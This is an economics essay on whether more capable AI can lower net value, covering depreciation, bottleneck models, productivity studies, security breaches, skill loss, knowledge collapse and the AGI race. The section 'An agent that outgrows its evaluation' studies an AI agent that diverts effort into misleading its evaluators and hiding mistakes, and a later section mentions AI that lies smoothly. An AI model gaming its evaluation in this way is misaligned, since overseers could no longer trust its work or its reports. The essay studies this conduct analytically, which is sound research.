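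Depreciation this fast hurts owners of old models, but it is also evidence that customers want newer ones. If extra capability were worthless or harmful to them, customers would have little reason to leave a model that already works, especially when switching means testing the new one and adapting their software to it. Some of the attraction is a lower price for the same performance, but the demand estimate, which adjusts for price, suggests that much of the switching reflects demand for greater capability.

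The speed of decline also determines how much a model must earn early on to pay for itself. If R is the model's yearly rate of revenue a month after launch, then its revenue over its whole life is worth M × R today. At the rates at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales had been growing, M is roughly 0.53 to 0.65 years. With a gross margin of 60%, the model repays a development cost C if

0.6 × M × R ≥ C,

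so R has to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times C. A $500 million training run would need a model that earns $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year soon after launch, which is easily within reach of the leading developers. The most expensive run in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s projections for the next generation, at $10 billion, would need $26 billion to $31 billion, or around two fifths of Anthropic's total revenue at its third-quarter pace.

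This test is too strict for a developer as a whole. Several models can come from one expensive training run, and the methods and data behind a successful model help build the next one. A developer's lead over its rivals shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than any one model's share does. A model that never repays its own cost may still be a good investment if it keeps the developer near the front.

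### One firm's gain and the industry's

Much of the revenue a developer gains from a better model is taken from rivals, so one firm's return can be positive when the industry's is negative. Suppose customers would spend $10 billion a year if all of them paid for a model. As in the demand equation, they divide in proportion to each model's appeal, which is 2 for firm A's model, 2 for firm B's and 1 for a free model. A and B therefore each have 40% of the customers, and the other 20% use the free model. An upgrade doubles a firm's appeal and costs $1 billion a year. Serving customers costs nothing, and prices stay the same.

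| | A's revenue | B's revenue | Combined revenue | Combined, after upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither upgrades | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Only A upgrades | 5.7 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Both upgrade | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

A's upgrade is profitable because it brings in $1.7 billion of revenue for $1 billion. But A takes $1.1 billion of that revenue from B, so the two firms together end up $0.4 billion worse off. B then has good reason to upgrade too, since doing so raises its revenue by $1.6 billion compared with not upgrading. Once both have upgraded, each firm is about $0.6 billion poorer than at the start, even though upgrading was the more profitable choice for each firm when it made it.

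Customers now have better models at the same prices, and some people who used the free model have found it worth paying for one. Industry profits leave out these gains, so the return to capability looks negative when measured by profits alone. Using actual market shares and standard pricing assumptions, the depreciation paper estimates that when a firm improves its model, the profit it takes from rivals is about three quarters of the benefit its customers get without paying for it. Leaving aside harms to third parties, the improvement is then worth about 17% more to firms and customers combined than to the firm that makes it.

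Firms still spend a lot of money competing without getting further ahead. Among model developers, 76% to 86% of annual spending goes to replacing capability that competitors have made obsolete. If all of them slowed down together, profits might well rise, but customers would wait longer for better models. High spending with thin profits is therefore compatible with any of the value curves, including one that never bends.

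### Intelligence that needs physical inputs

Customers may be willing to pay for better models even if the economy as a whole gains little. In their Brookings working paper, neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu explain that gains in output might run out because making things requires physical work as well as intelligence. A better lesson plan helps a school, but someone still has to teach the class, and a smarter controller can't make a machine run faster than its parts allow.

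Kording and Marinescu combine physical production P and intelligence I in a standard formula for total output Y. In a simple version with equal weights,

Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below zero, the two are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. If it is between zero and one, they are substitutes, and enough intelligence can make up for a shortage of physical production. With physical production fixed at 1:

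| Intelligence I | Output, complements (ρ = −1) | Output, substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I), which can't exceed 2P. When P = 1, raising I from 1 to 10 adds 0.82 to output, and all further increases together add less than 0.2. The slope is 2/(1 + I)², which is always positive, so output levels off but never falls as I increases.

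People who expect modest effects from AI and people who expect an explosion can both use this model, but they disagree about the value of ρ. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline value from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing. At that value, physical production and intelligence are complements. They also point out that very intelligent people aren't proportionately more successful. Both pieces of evidence are indirect, since neither manufacturing machines nor very intelligent people are much like a large number of cheap AI workers.

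The ceiling also stays constant only if physical production, P, does. If P doubles, the ceiling doubles, so AI that designs better robots or speeds up construction could raise it. The model can't produce a peak in output, because output in the formula rises whenever either input does. It therefore gives a reason to expect a plateau but isn't evidence against a decline.

### Falling wages with rising output

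In the Brookings simulation, wages fall because automation moves workers out of intelligence work and into the physical sector, where crowding reduces how much each worker adds. Automation also raises total output, which pushes wages up, so wages fall only if the effect of crowding is larger.

A small example, again using Y = 2PI/(P + I) and with a workforce of size 1, shows both effects. Physical production, P, is the square root of the labour in that sector, because the machines are fixed and each extra worker adds less. Intelligence, I, is 4/9 of the labour in the intelligence sector, plus whatever AI supplies. Workers move to whichever sector pays more, and pay equals what the last worker adds.

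| Intelligence from AI | Share of workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.82 | 0.83 |

When AI first takes over all the intelligence work, output rises by 150% and wages fall by 22%. The owners of machines and AI get the rest of the output. More AI then makes physical work more valuable, and wages rise well above their original level.

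When wages stop rising depends on how fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu's baseline holds the amount of AI capital fixed while automation spreads. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after it is complete. Their model also makes the testable prediction that wages can't fall unless the share of people working in the intelligence sector has shrunk.

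### Bottlenecks in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds a similar plateau in scientific progress. A research project involves many tasks, and a laboratory with a fixed budget gives each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Because the tasks depend on one another, the slowest ones hold back the rest. Estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields suggest that in a typical field, task outputs combine roughly like a harmonic mean, an average that low values dominate.

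Suppose people account for two thirds of the budget and machines for one third, which is close to the American average for research. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and the laboratory adjusts its spending, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1/(⅔ + ⅓/√λ)².

As λ grows without limit, the machines' part of the formula disappears and leaves 1/(⅔)², or 2.25. Infinitely good machines would little more than double the pace, because the laboratory would still have to pay people for all the other tasks. The limit is lower still if AI can do only half of the non-human tasks and the rest need microscopes, buildings or materials:

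| AI productivity multiplied by | Progress, if AI does all machine tasks | Progress, if AI does half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.04 | 1.38 |
| Infinity | 2.25 | 1.44 |

If a laboratory's output is the progress it makes each year, that output plateaus, while knowledge keeps accumulating at a faster rate than before. Much like the Brookings formula, Jones's model rules out a decline by assumption, because in it laboratories use a machine only where it is at least as cost-effective as a person.

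The limit rises steeply if AI takes over tasks that people now do. Infinitely capable AI could raise the rate of progress at most fourfold by taking over 25% of human research tasks, and at most 225-fold by taking over 90%. However intelligent AI is, it has to take over about half of these tasks to raise the rate tenfold. Jones therefore expects very large gains in fields like pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller gains in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort.

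### Tasks that only a better model can do

A plateau of this kind depends on a fixed division of work between people and AI. But a more capable model could do tasks that earlier models couldn't, so usefulness might level off on old tasks while models keep becoming useful for new ones.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more direct measures of this. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

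Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project. A client can first let an AI agent try, which costs $25 including the time to check the result, and hire the freelancer if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the client saves 200p − 25 dollars on average:

| Success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$20 |
| 12.5% | $0 |
| 21% | $17 |
| 41.3% | $58 |

At a 2.5% success rate, the client would be better off not using the agent, and extra capability was worth nothing until the rate passed 12.5%. Each percentage point above that saved the client another $2. The return to capability therefore increased, contrary to what one would expect from the plateau on tasks that AI already did well.

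The gain is easy to overstate. Freelance projects of this kind are done on a computer, so success at them doesn't directly ease the physical limits in the Brookings model. The best agent still fell short on most projects, as models did in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. And if running the agent and checking its work cost $100 per project instead of $25, even a 41.3% success rate would lose money.

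### More code and a smaller rise in software

AI has changed working practices most in programming, so programming should show whether more capable tools lead to more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

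Because the share of changes that were reversed stayed constant as the total doubled, there were twice as many reversals, but also about twice as many changes that lasted. The more serious problem is that the study measured output in pull requests, which the firm had ordered developers to double, so they could have split their work into smaller pieces. The study shows that AI can increase the quantity of code without lowering its quality, but the amount of useful software could have grown much less than the number of pull requests.

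Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Bottlenecks could easily account for a gap that large. If coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the original time, and the number of releases rises by 30%. Infinitely fast coding would raise it by only 56%. The 36% was chosen to fit, so this shows only that the numbers are compatible with bottlenecks. The increase in coding activity might also include more code that nobody needed.

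Download figures suggest a further limit outside the firm. People have limited time to try new software, and extra releases may mostly compete with one another. Users can still benefit if the new software is better or suits them more closely, which a download count would miss. Even so, the benefit to users probably grew by no more than the 30% increase in releases.

Both studies measure AI's effect on programmers, not the effect of a better model compared with a worse one, so they can't locate a peak in capability. They are useful evidence about where bottlenecks occur between capability and output, and even the smallest effect they found on output was positive.

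### Losses during adoption

Some firms will find that output falls when they start using AI. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in a 2021 paper of that name. A new general-purpose technology works well only after a firm has retrained its staff, reorganized its work and collected the right data. This takes working time immediately, while the benefits come later. Standard accounts record the cost but mostly don't count the new skills and methods as investment.

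Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and redesign the firm's work around AI:

| Year | Workers making units | Output per worker making units | Total output | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.02 | 91.8 | −8.2 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.08 | 97.2 | −11.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.20 | 120.0 | +9.0 |

An analyst whose data ended after the first or second year would correctly report that AI had lowered the firm's output so far. Part of the loss arises because the accounts omit the value of the redesign. Counting the redesign at the ten units a year it displaced would raise first-year output to 101.8, a small gain.

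The J-curve is a dip over time at a given level of capability, which is different from a fall in value as capability rises. One way to distinguish them is to compare firms that adopted AI at the same time but use models of different strength. If early disruption causes the poor results, all the firms should do badly at first and then recover. If the cause is capability, the firms with stronger models should keep doing worse after the disruption has passed.

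The explanation can also become an excuse, because almost any loss can be described as the early part of a recovery. Anyone who offers it should say what the firm is building while it makes losses and roughly when output should pass its old level. In the example, a firm still below 100 in the fifth year would have good reason to doubt its plan.

Rapid turnover of models makes the recovery harder to reach. If a model loses half its market share in 12 weeks and a redesign takes two years, a firm will see many new models before it finishes adapting to the first. Retrained staff and better data should carry over from one model to the next, but procedures built around a particular model's weaknesses may not. A firm that rebuilt its procedures for every release could keep losing money indefinitely, even though each model was better than the last.

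## How greater capability could lower net value

Greater capability can lower net value only if it makes something else worse, such as the damage from a security breach or the skills of the people who use the AI. A firm that loses money while it reorganizes around AI is not necessarily an example, because it might do no better with a less capable system. Several theorists have built models in which greater capability lowers net value. Their results depend on their assumptions, and most of the numbers below are illustrative.

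### Wider access and costlier breaches

Firms often give a more capable AI system access to more data and more freedom to act. In Choi's model, this makes security breaches more damaging. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, X, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)X − X²/2 − [X/(X + d)]λθX − d.

Here θ is capability, and μ is the benefit of deployment that doesn't depend on capability, such as gains from standardizing work. The second term is the rising cost of reorganizing more of the firm. The chance of a breach is X/(X + d), and the damage it does is λθX, where λ measures the severity of breaches. The key assumption is that access grows in proportion to capability, which is why θ appears in the damage term.

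Setting the slope with respect to d to zero gives d = X(√(λθ) − 1) when λθ is above 1. (Otherwise, extra security isn't worth its cost.) Substituting this into the profit leaves

(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))X − X²/2.

The best X equals the expression in brackets, and the firm's value is half its square:

V = ½(θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))².

With λ = 4 and μ = 5, this gives:

| Capability θ | Deployment X | Productivity gain | Expected breach loss | Security spending | Value V |
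|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 37.5 | 18 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6 | 108 | 48 | 42 | 18 |

Between θ = 1 and θ = 4, the productivity gain rises by 2.5, but breach losses and security spending together rise by 5. In general, one more unit of capability adds 1 to the productivity of each unit of deployment and √(λ/θ) to its security cost. The security cost grows faster until θ = λ, which is 4 here, so value falls up to that point and then rises without limit, giving the curve a dip rather than a peak. A firm with a model at θ = 1 would refuse any upgrade short of θ = 9. If it could keep the old model, its value would stay at 4.5 until then.

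The dip disappears if the firm limits access independently of capability. Breach damage is then λX, and value becomes ½(θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ)², which equals 4.5, 18, 60.5 and 162 at the four capability levels in the table.

The dip also requires μ to be positive, which is a less obvious weakness. With μ = 5, an AI system with almost no capability is worth 12.5 under the formulas, because deploying it still brings the benefits of standardized work. Most of the decline is a loss of those benefits. With μ = 0, the firm would deploy nothing until θ reached about 14, so value would stay at zero until that point and then rise, with no dip.

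Outsiders can fare much worse than the firm. Suppose every dollar a breach costs the firm also costs other people a dollar. At θ = 16 the firm is 18 ahead, but outsiders lose 48, so social net value is −30. Social net value is still falling at θ = 16, well past the point where the firm's own value has recovered, and turns positive only above about θ = 51.

Some evidence suggests that firms control access poorly. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. But this doesn't show that access grows with capability, and Choi says no existing dataset records how the two are related. The model also leaves out attackers who respond to the firm's choices and AI that helps with defence. Including them could make the dip deeper or shallower.

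Researchers could test the mechanism by following firms for which breaches are expensive and comparing those that have strict access controls with those that don't. If the mechanism holds, firms without strict controls should deploy less AI as models improve, or at least stop expanding their use of it. If they keep deploying more, Choi's dip doesn't describe those firms.

### An agent that outgrows its evaluation

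The capability trap conjecture in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* concerns an AI agent that gets better at misleading its evaluators. The agent's effort budget, B, represents its capability. The evaluation covers only some qualities of the agent's work, and the paper proves that the agent puts too little effort into the rest.

This result doesn't produce a peak. If the evaluation stays the same, a bigger budget raises effort on every quality, including the unchecked ones, so the person the agent works for still gains.

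Giving the agent more tools can make the evaluation less complete. The paper counts at least one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The agent's work could still improve overall, but the developer would be checking a smaller share of it.

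The conjecture adds a threshold above which the agent spends some effort on making its work harder to evaluate. A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose x units of honest work are worth 10√x to the employer and earn the agent the same reward, while each unit of effort spent misleading the evaluator earns a reward of 1. One more unit of honest work earns about 5/√x, which falls to 1 at x = 25. An agent with up to 25 units of effort therefore spends them all on honest work, and an agent with more spends the excess on misleading the evaluator.

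| Effort budget B | Value if misleading effort is merely wasted | Value if each unit also does 0.5 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 50 | 40 |
| 65 | 50 | 30 |

The threshold alone makes value level off. Value falls only if the manipulation does damage, for instance by hiding mistakes that someone would otherwise have corrected.

The paper leaves three steps unproved. It assumes that evaluations never cover more as agents become more capable, which could be wrong if developers use stronger models as evaluators. It does not show in general that the reward for manipulation overtakes the reward for work at a single threshold, nor does it show that the resulting loss outweighs the benefit of a more capable agent.

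In the reward-model experiments, developers optimized harder against a fixed proxy, whereas here the agent's ability makes the proxy less reliable. A test would therefore keep the evaluator fixed while increasing the agent's capability, and have experts audit a sample of the work at much greater expense. If the trap exists, the evaluator's scores should keep rising while the experts' scores fall, and upgrading the evaluator should reverse the fall in the experts' scores.

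### Why firms might race towards a loss

Firms may keep increasing AI capability even if they expect a loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. As more firms join the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

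Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm may as well try to win the AI race because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it if it avoids catastrophe, but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −20 to every firm. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a firm that loses the race expects −8. Two evenly matched firms therefore expect −5 each if both race. A firm that drops out expects −8, because its rival carries on. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them at 0.

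The possible catastrophe lowers the payoffs from winning and losing by the same amount, so winning is always better by 6, even if the catastrophe is made a hundred times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. Waiting offers no protection against the catastrophe if it is equally likely whoever wins.

The argument depends on how much one firm's withdrawal would lower the risk. In the example, a firm should drop out if doing so would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to below 25%, since it would then expect to lose less than 5. A drop that large is plausible with two firms, because the remaining one could take its time, but much less plausible with ten.

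A credible agreement would also stop the race in the example, because no firm gains by starting it alone. But a rival that estimated the risk at 20% would expect to gain 4 from winning and would race anyway. Firms therefore need to agree about the danger as well as trust each other's promises. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

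Limiting firms' resources has less predictable effects. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. With fewer competitors, firms may put enough of the extra money into safety to reduce the risk.

The model explains why a fall in value might not stop investment, but it doesn't show how value changes with capability. Even the winner can end up with a net loss, without counting harm to the public. To test the model, researchers could measure the share of computing and staff that AI developers devote to safety before and after a competitor enters or leaves; the share should fall when one enters. If one developer makes a binding commitment to slow down and its rivals speed up, the model's prediction about commitments is wrong.

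### Heavier use and lost skill

People who let AI do their work get less practice. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model the effect on a worker whose skill, S, moves towards 1 − u, where u is the share of work that uses AI and 1 is the worker's full potential. Someone who uses AI half the time eventually keeps half of that potential. In the version where AI helps experts and novices equally, output is

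S + αu − u².

The parameter α is how productive the AI is. The squared term reflects that people delegate the easiest work first. Once skill has settled at 1 − u, output is

1 + (α − 1)u − u².

Long-run output is a quadratic function of use, u, and peaks at u = (α − 1)/2 if α, the tool's productivity, is above 1. For any fixed amount of use, output rises linearly with α. Heavier use can therefore lower long-run output, but a more productive tool can lower it only by leading people to use it more.

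In Caosun and Aral's main example, a decision-maker who cares less about the future than the present chooses u = (α − 0.75)/2:

| Productivity of AI α | Share of work using AI | Long-run skill | Output at adoption | Long-run output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 0.38 | 1.86 | 1.23 |

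As α rises, long-run output dips by at most 1.6% and then recovers. Adopting AI can still be rational at values of α within the dip, because the early gains outweigh the small loss later.

A worker who makes this choice freely isn't worse off over a whole career. The "augmentation trap" arises when someone else makes it. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The manager gets much of the early gain, and the worker bears more of the loss of skill.

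Caosun and Aral also say that α describes a way of using AI rather than the technology itself. The same language model might have a high α for filling in report templates and a low one for advising clients on strategy. A better model could raise α, but so could a change in how the firm organizes its work.

There is more experimental evidence that using AI harms people's skills than that more capable AI harms them further. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers who learned a programming library with AI scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, with no significant gain in productivity. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions kept more of their skill than those who simply delegated. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a finding that after endoscopists had worked with AI for 12 weeks,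 the rate at which they found precancerous growths without it fell by 21%. Both findings compare people with and without AI, so they can't show whether a stronger model harms skills more than a weaker one.

Park and colleagues' model links skill loss to AI capability because people delegate more when AI is better than they are. In their simulations, average human skill is above 0.80 when AI capability is below 0.80, but only 0.16 when capability reaches 0.90. Human skill collapses in these simulations, but net value also depends on how well the AI does the work. They tested part of the model on school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation. A good fit to these data is weak evidence of a threshold for AI.

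Lost skill could make a decline hard to reverse. Customers can usually avoid a worse model by going back to an older one, but they can't immediately go back to working without AI if they have forgotten how. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), skill loss doesn't change the point at which experts adopt AI, but it makes going back to unaided work harder the longer they have used AI. Someone who stops using AI has to relearn the skill before they give up and switch back.

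A useful experiment would vary model strength and amount of use separately. Researchers could assign people to use a weaker or stronger model for a quarter or three quarters of their work, then test everyone without AI some months later. If skill loss depends on the amount of use but not on the model's strength, it would help to limit how much work people delegate, but not how capable the model is.

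### When better AI makes people try less

Aouad and colleagues show more directly how better AI could lower output. In their basic model, a worker's effort and skill and the AI's help all contribute to a task. Better AI lets the worker put in less effort, but output never falls. Two additions to the model can make output fall.

The first is that workers gain skill through effort and lose it over time. Suppose skill is worth one unit of input, and every worker tops up the total to two units if skill and AI fall short. Output is 5 per unit of input up to two units and 4 per unit beyond that. If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers equals the unskilled workers' effort plus 0.01, average output is:

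| Units of help from AI | Effort by unskilled workers | Share of workers with the skill | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 29% | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1% | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1% | 12.0 |

At an AI capability of 1.6, skilled workers with AI produce more than the others, and many workers are still skilled. At 2.0, beginners no longer need to try, so almost nobody becomes skilled. Above 2.0, there is hardly any skill left to lose, and better AI raises output again. With more levels of skill, output can dip several times. Aouad and colleagues' proof requires skills to fade quickly, so they expect the problem more with a newly learned programming library than with basic skills.

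The second addition is unreliability. Suppose AI helps half the time and fails completely otherwise, and the worker has to decide how hard to try before finding out. Let output be 10x − x²/2, where x is effort plus any help from the AI, and let effort cost the worker 4 per unit:

| Help when AI works | Effort | Average output | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 42 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 24 |
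| 8 | 2 | 34 | 26 |

Output falls because the worker relies on help that often doesn't come. But a worker who keeps the output and bears the effort is better off each time, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the output they lose. An employer who pays a fixed wage and receives only the output is worse off. The same improvement in AI can therefore have a positive return for one person and a negative one for another.

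An employer could test whether a more capable model leads workers to check less and produce worse output. It would give randomly chosen workers a model that does better work when it succeeds but fails as often as the current one, then compare them with workers who kept the current model. The failure rates need to be equal because greater reliability alone could raise output.

### Shared knowledge and a true peak

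In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) find that net value rises with AI's accuracy up to a single peak, then falls. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study a case also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but nobody pays them for that. When AI advises on the particular case, people study less, and general knowledge goes out of date faster than they replace it.

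A simple version works as follows. X is the precision of general knowledge, τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and e is effort. Let G(z) be the chance that a normally distributed error with variance 1/z is smaller than 1. People choose e to maximize

G(X)G(0.5 + e + τ) − e²/2,

which is the chance of a good decision minus the cost of effort. The next generation inherits X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + 100e) + 0.1.

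The 100e is what people add to general knowledge, and the 0.1 represents knowledge going out of date. Solving for the level at which X stays constant gives the long-run result (the constants are arbitrary):

| Accuracy of AI τ | General knowledge X | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

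Welfare peaks at about τ = 3.5 and then falls towards zero. No individual would choose less accurate advice, because each person's effort has a negligible effect on what everyone knows. If effort responds very strongly to incentives, the decline can be sudden. Above some level of accuracy, general knowledge collapses to zero however much there was at the start.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. If AI adds 5 units per generation in the example, where people working without AI add about 30, general knowledge never falls below 5, and welfare rises towards 0.97 instead of collapsing. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their main results survive if AI-generated knowledge is a weak enough substitute for human effort. But they also cite AI's role in designing new proteins as an advance in scientific knowledge, which makes the assumption of no contribution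 hard to defend.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI. It reports a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. That fits the first part of the mechanism, in which people contribute less. To test the rest, researchers would need to check whether the general knowledge available to people, including what AI produces, gets worse in the fields where AI advice is most accurate, and whether decisions there eventually get worse too.

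### When limits help

Greater ability can also be a disadvantage in dealings with others. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) starts from the familiar point that a negotiator can benefit from being unable to make concessions. Suppose a buyer values something at 100 and the seller would accept anything above 60. If they split the difference, the price is 80. A buyer's agent that can't pay more than 70, and can prove it, may get the item for 70. But if the seller needs at least 75, the same limit prevents a deal.

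Grace argues that greater capability can also make an agent harder to trust. A promise is worth more when the person making it would find it hard to break. People learn to trust each other partly because they can't fully control their expressions or easily become someone else. An AI system that can lie smoothly and switch between personalities gives others less evidence for judging whether to trust it. Similarly, a firm might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system if it can be sure that the human, but not the AI, is unable to hack its accounts.

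These disadvantages come from particular abilities, such as lying and hacking, rather than from capability in general. Grace knows of no case where a creature alone in the universe would be better off less capable. Reliable outside controls could also replace some of the missing limits. An AI accountant that can read the accounts but cannot move money may be trustworthy enough, however good it is at hacking other systems.

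An experiment could have people negotiate with two versions of an AI agent that differ only in one restriction, and truthfully tell them about the restriction. If the restricted agent gets better terms, or if people trust it with more, the restriction has value. If the advantage disappears once people can verify what the unrestricted agent is doing, better oversight would work as well as lower capability.

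### How the curves differ from a quadratic

Choi's curve turns the usual quadratic upside down. The formula for the firm's deployment can be rewritten as

(√θ − √λ)² + μ + 1 − λ,

a quadratic in the square root of capability with a minimum where the usual model has a maximum. The skill models of Caosun and Aral and of Aouad and colleagues also produce dips as AI improves. Caosun and Aral do have an ordinary quadratic peak, but it is in the amount of use.

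Acemoglu and colleagues' welfare curve has a lasting peak in capability, at least when capability is measured by the accuracy of AI advice, but the curve isn't symmetrical. A quadratic with the same peak and value at τ = 0 would give welfare of 0.37 at τ = 8 and −1.0 at τ = 12. The actual values in the example are 0.70 and 0.41, and welfare never falls below zero.

The difference matters for policy. The MIT Stone Center, which published Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A cap makes sense if value has a lasting peak. But in Choi's example, a cap at θ = 4 would hold the firm at the worst possible point, whereas limiting the system's access would raise value from 2 to 18.

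## Measuring the benefits and harms of added capability

A cap on AI's accuracy makes sense only if somebody can tell where net social value starts to fall, but nobody observes it directly. Revenue, productivity studies and incident reports each cover part of it. An analyst has to fill in the rest with assumptions, and those assumptions can easily change whether the estimate is positive or negative.

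### Estimating the value of one upgrade

Suppose a developer replaces a model that has 20 million users with a better one. To estimate what the upgrade is worth to society, an analyst has to:

1. choose the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the upgrade;
2. count benefits beyond the developer's revenue;
3. count harms to people outside the transaction;
4. set a time horizon;
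5. decide whose gains and losses count.

Estimates of a new model's benefits and harms often depend most on what it is compared with. Suppose 20 million users each get $300 a year of benefit from the new model, beyond what they pay, and got $270 from the old one. The new model is worth $6 billion a year to its users compared with having no AI, but $600 million compared with the old model. If a rival would have released something equally good three months later, the upgrade brings users only three months of that gain, or $150 million. Similarly, if fraudsters would have had the rival's model by spring, only the fraud before spring counts as a harm of the upgrade.

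Now take the old model as the counterfactual and add $200 million a year of extra profit for the developer. Suppose the harm to outsiders starts at $300 million a year and grows by the same amount each year, as skills fade or criminals learn what the model can do. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Benefit to users and developer | Harm to outsiders | Net value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
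| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Analysts can agree on what the model can do and still disagree about whether to approve the upgrade. One who counts three years of effects would approve it, but one who counts five would not, because the total is then −$0.5 billion. If half the harm falls on foreigners and a national government excludes that harm, the five-year total is +$1.75 billion.

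Adding up dollars also treats a dollar lost by a poor person as no worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. An analyst who disagrees can give poorer people's losses more weight, but then has to defend the weights.

### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. It is the main benefit that revenue doesn't measure, and it is large for AI because most people use chatbots for free.

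To measure it, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value of a month's access. The researchers then multiplied the average by 12 months and by the number of users aged 18 to 64:

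| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
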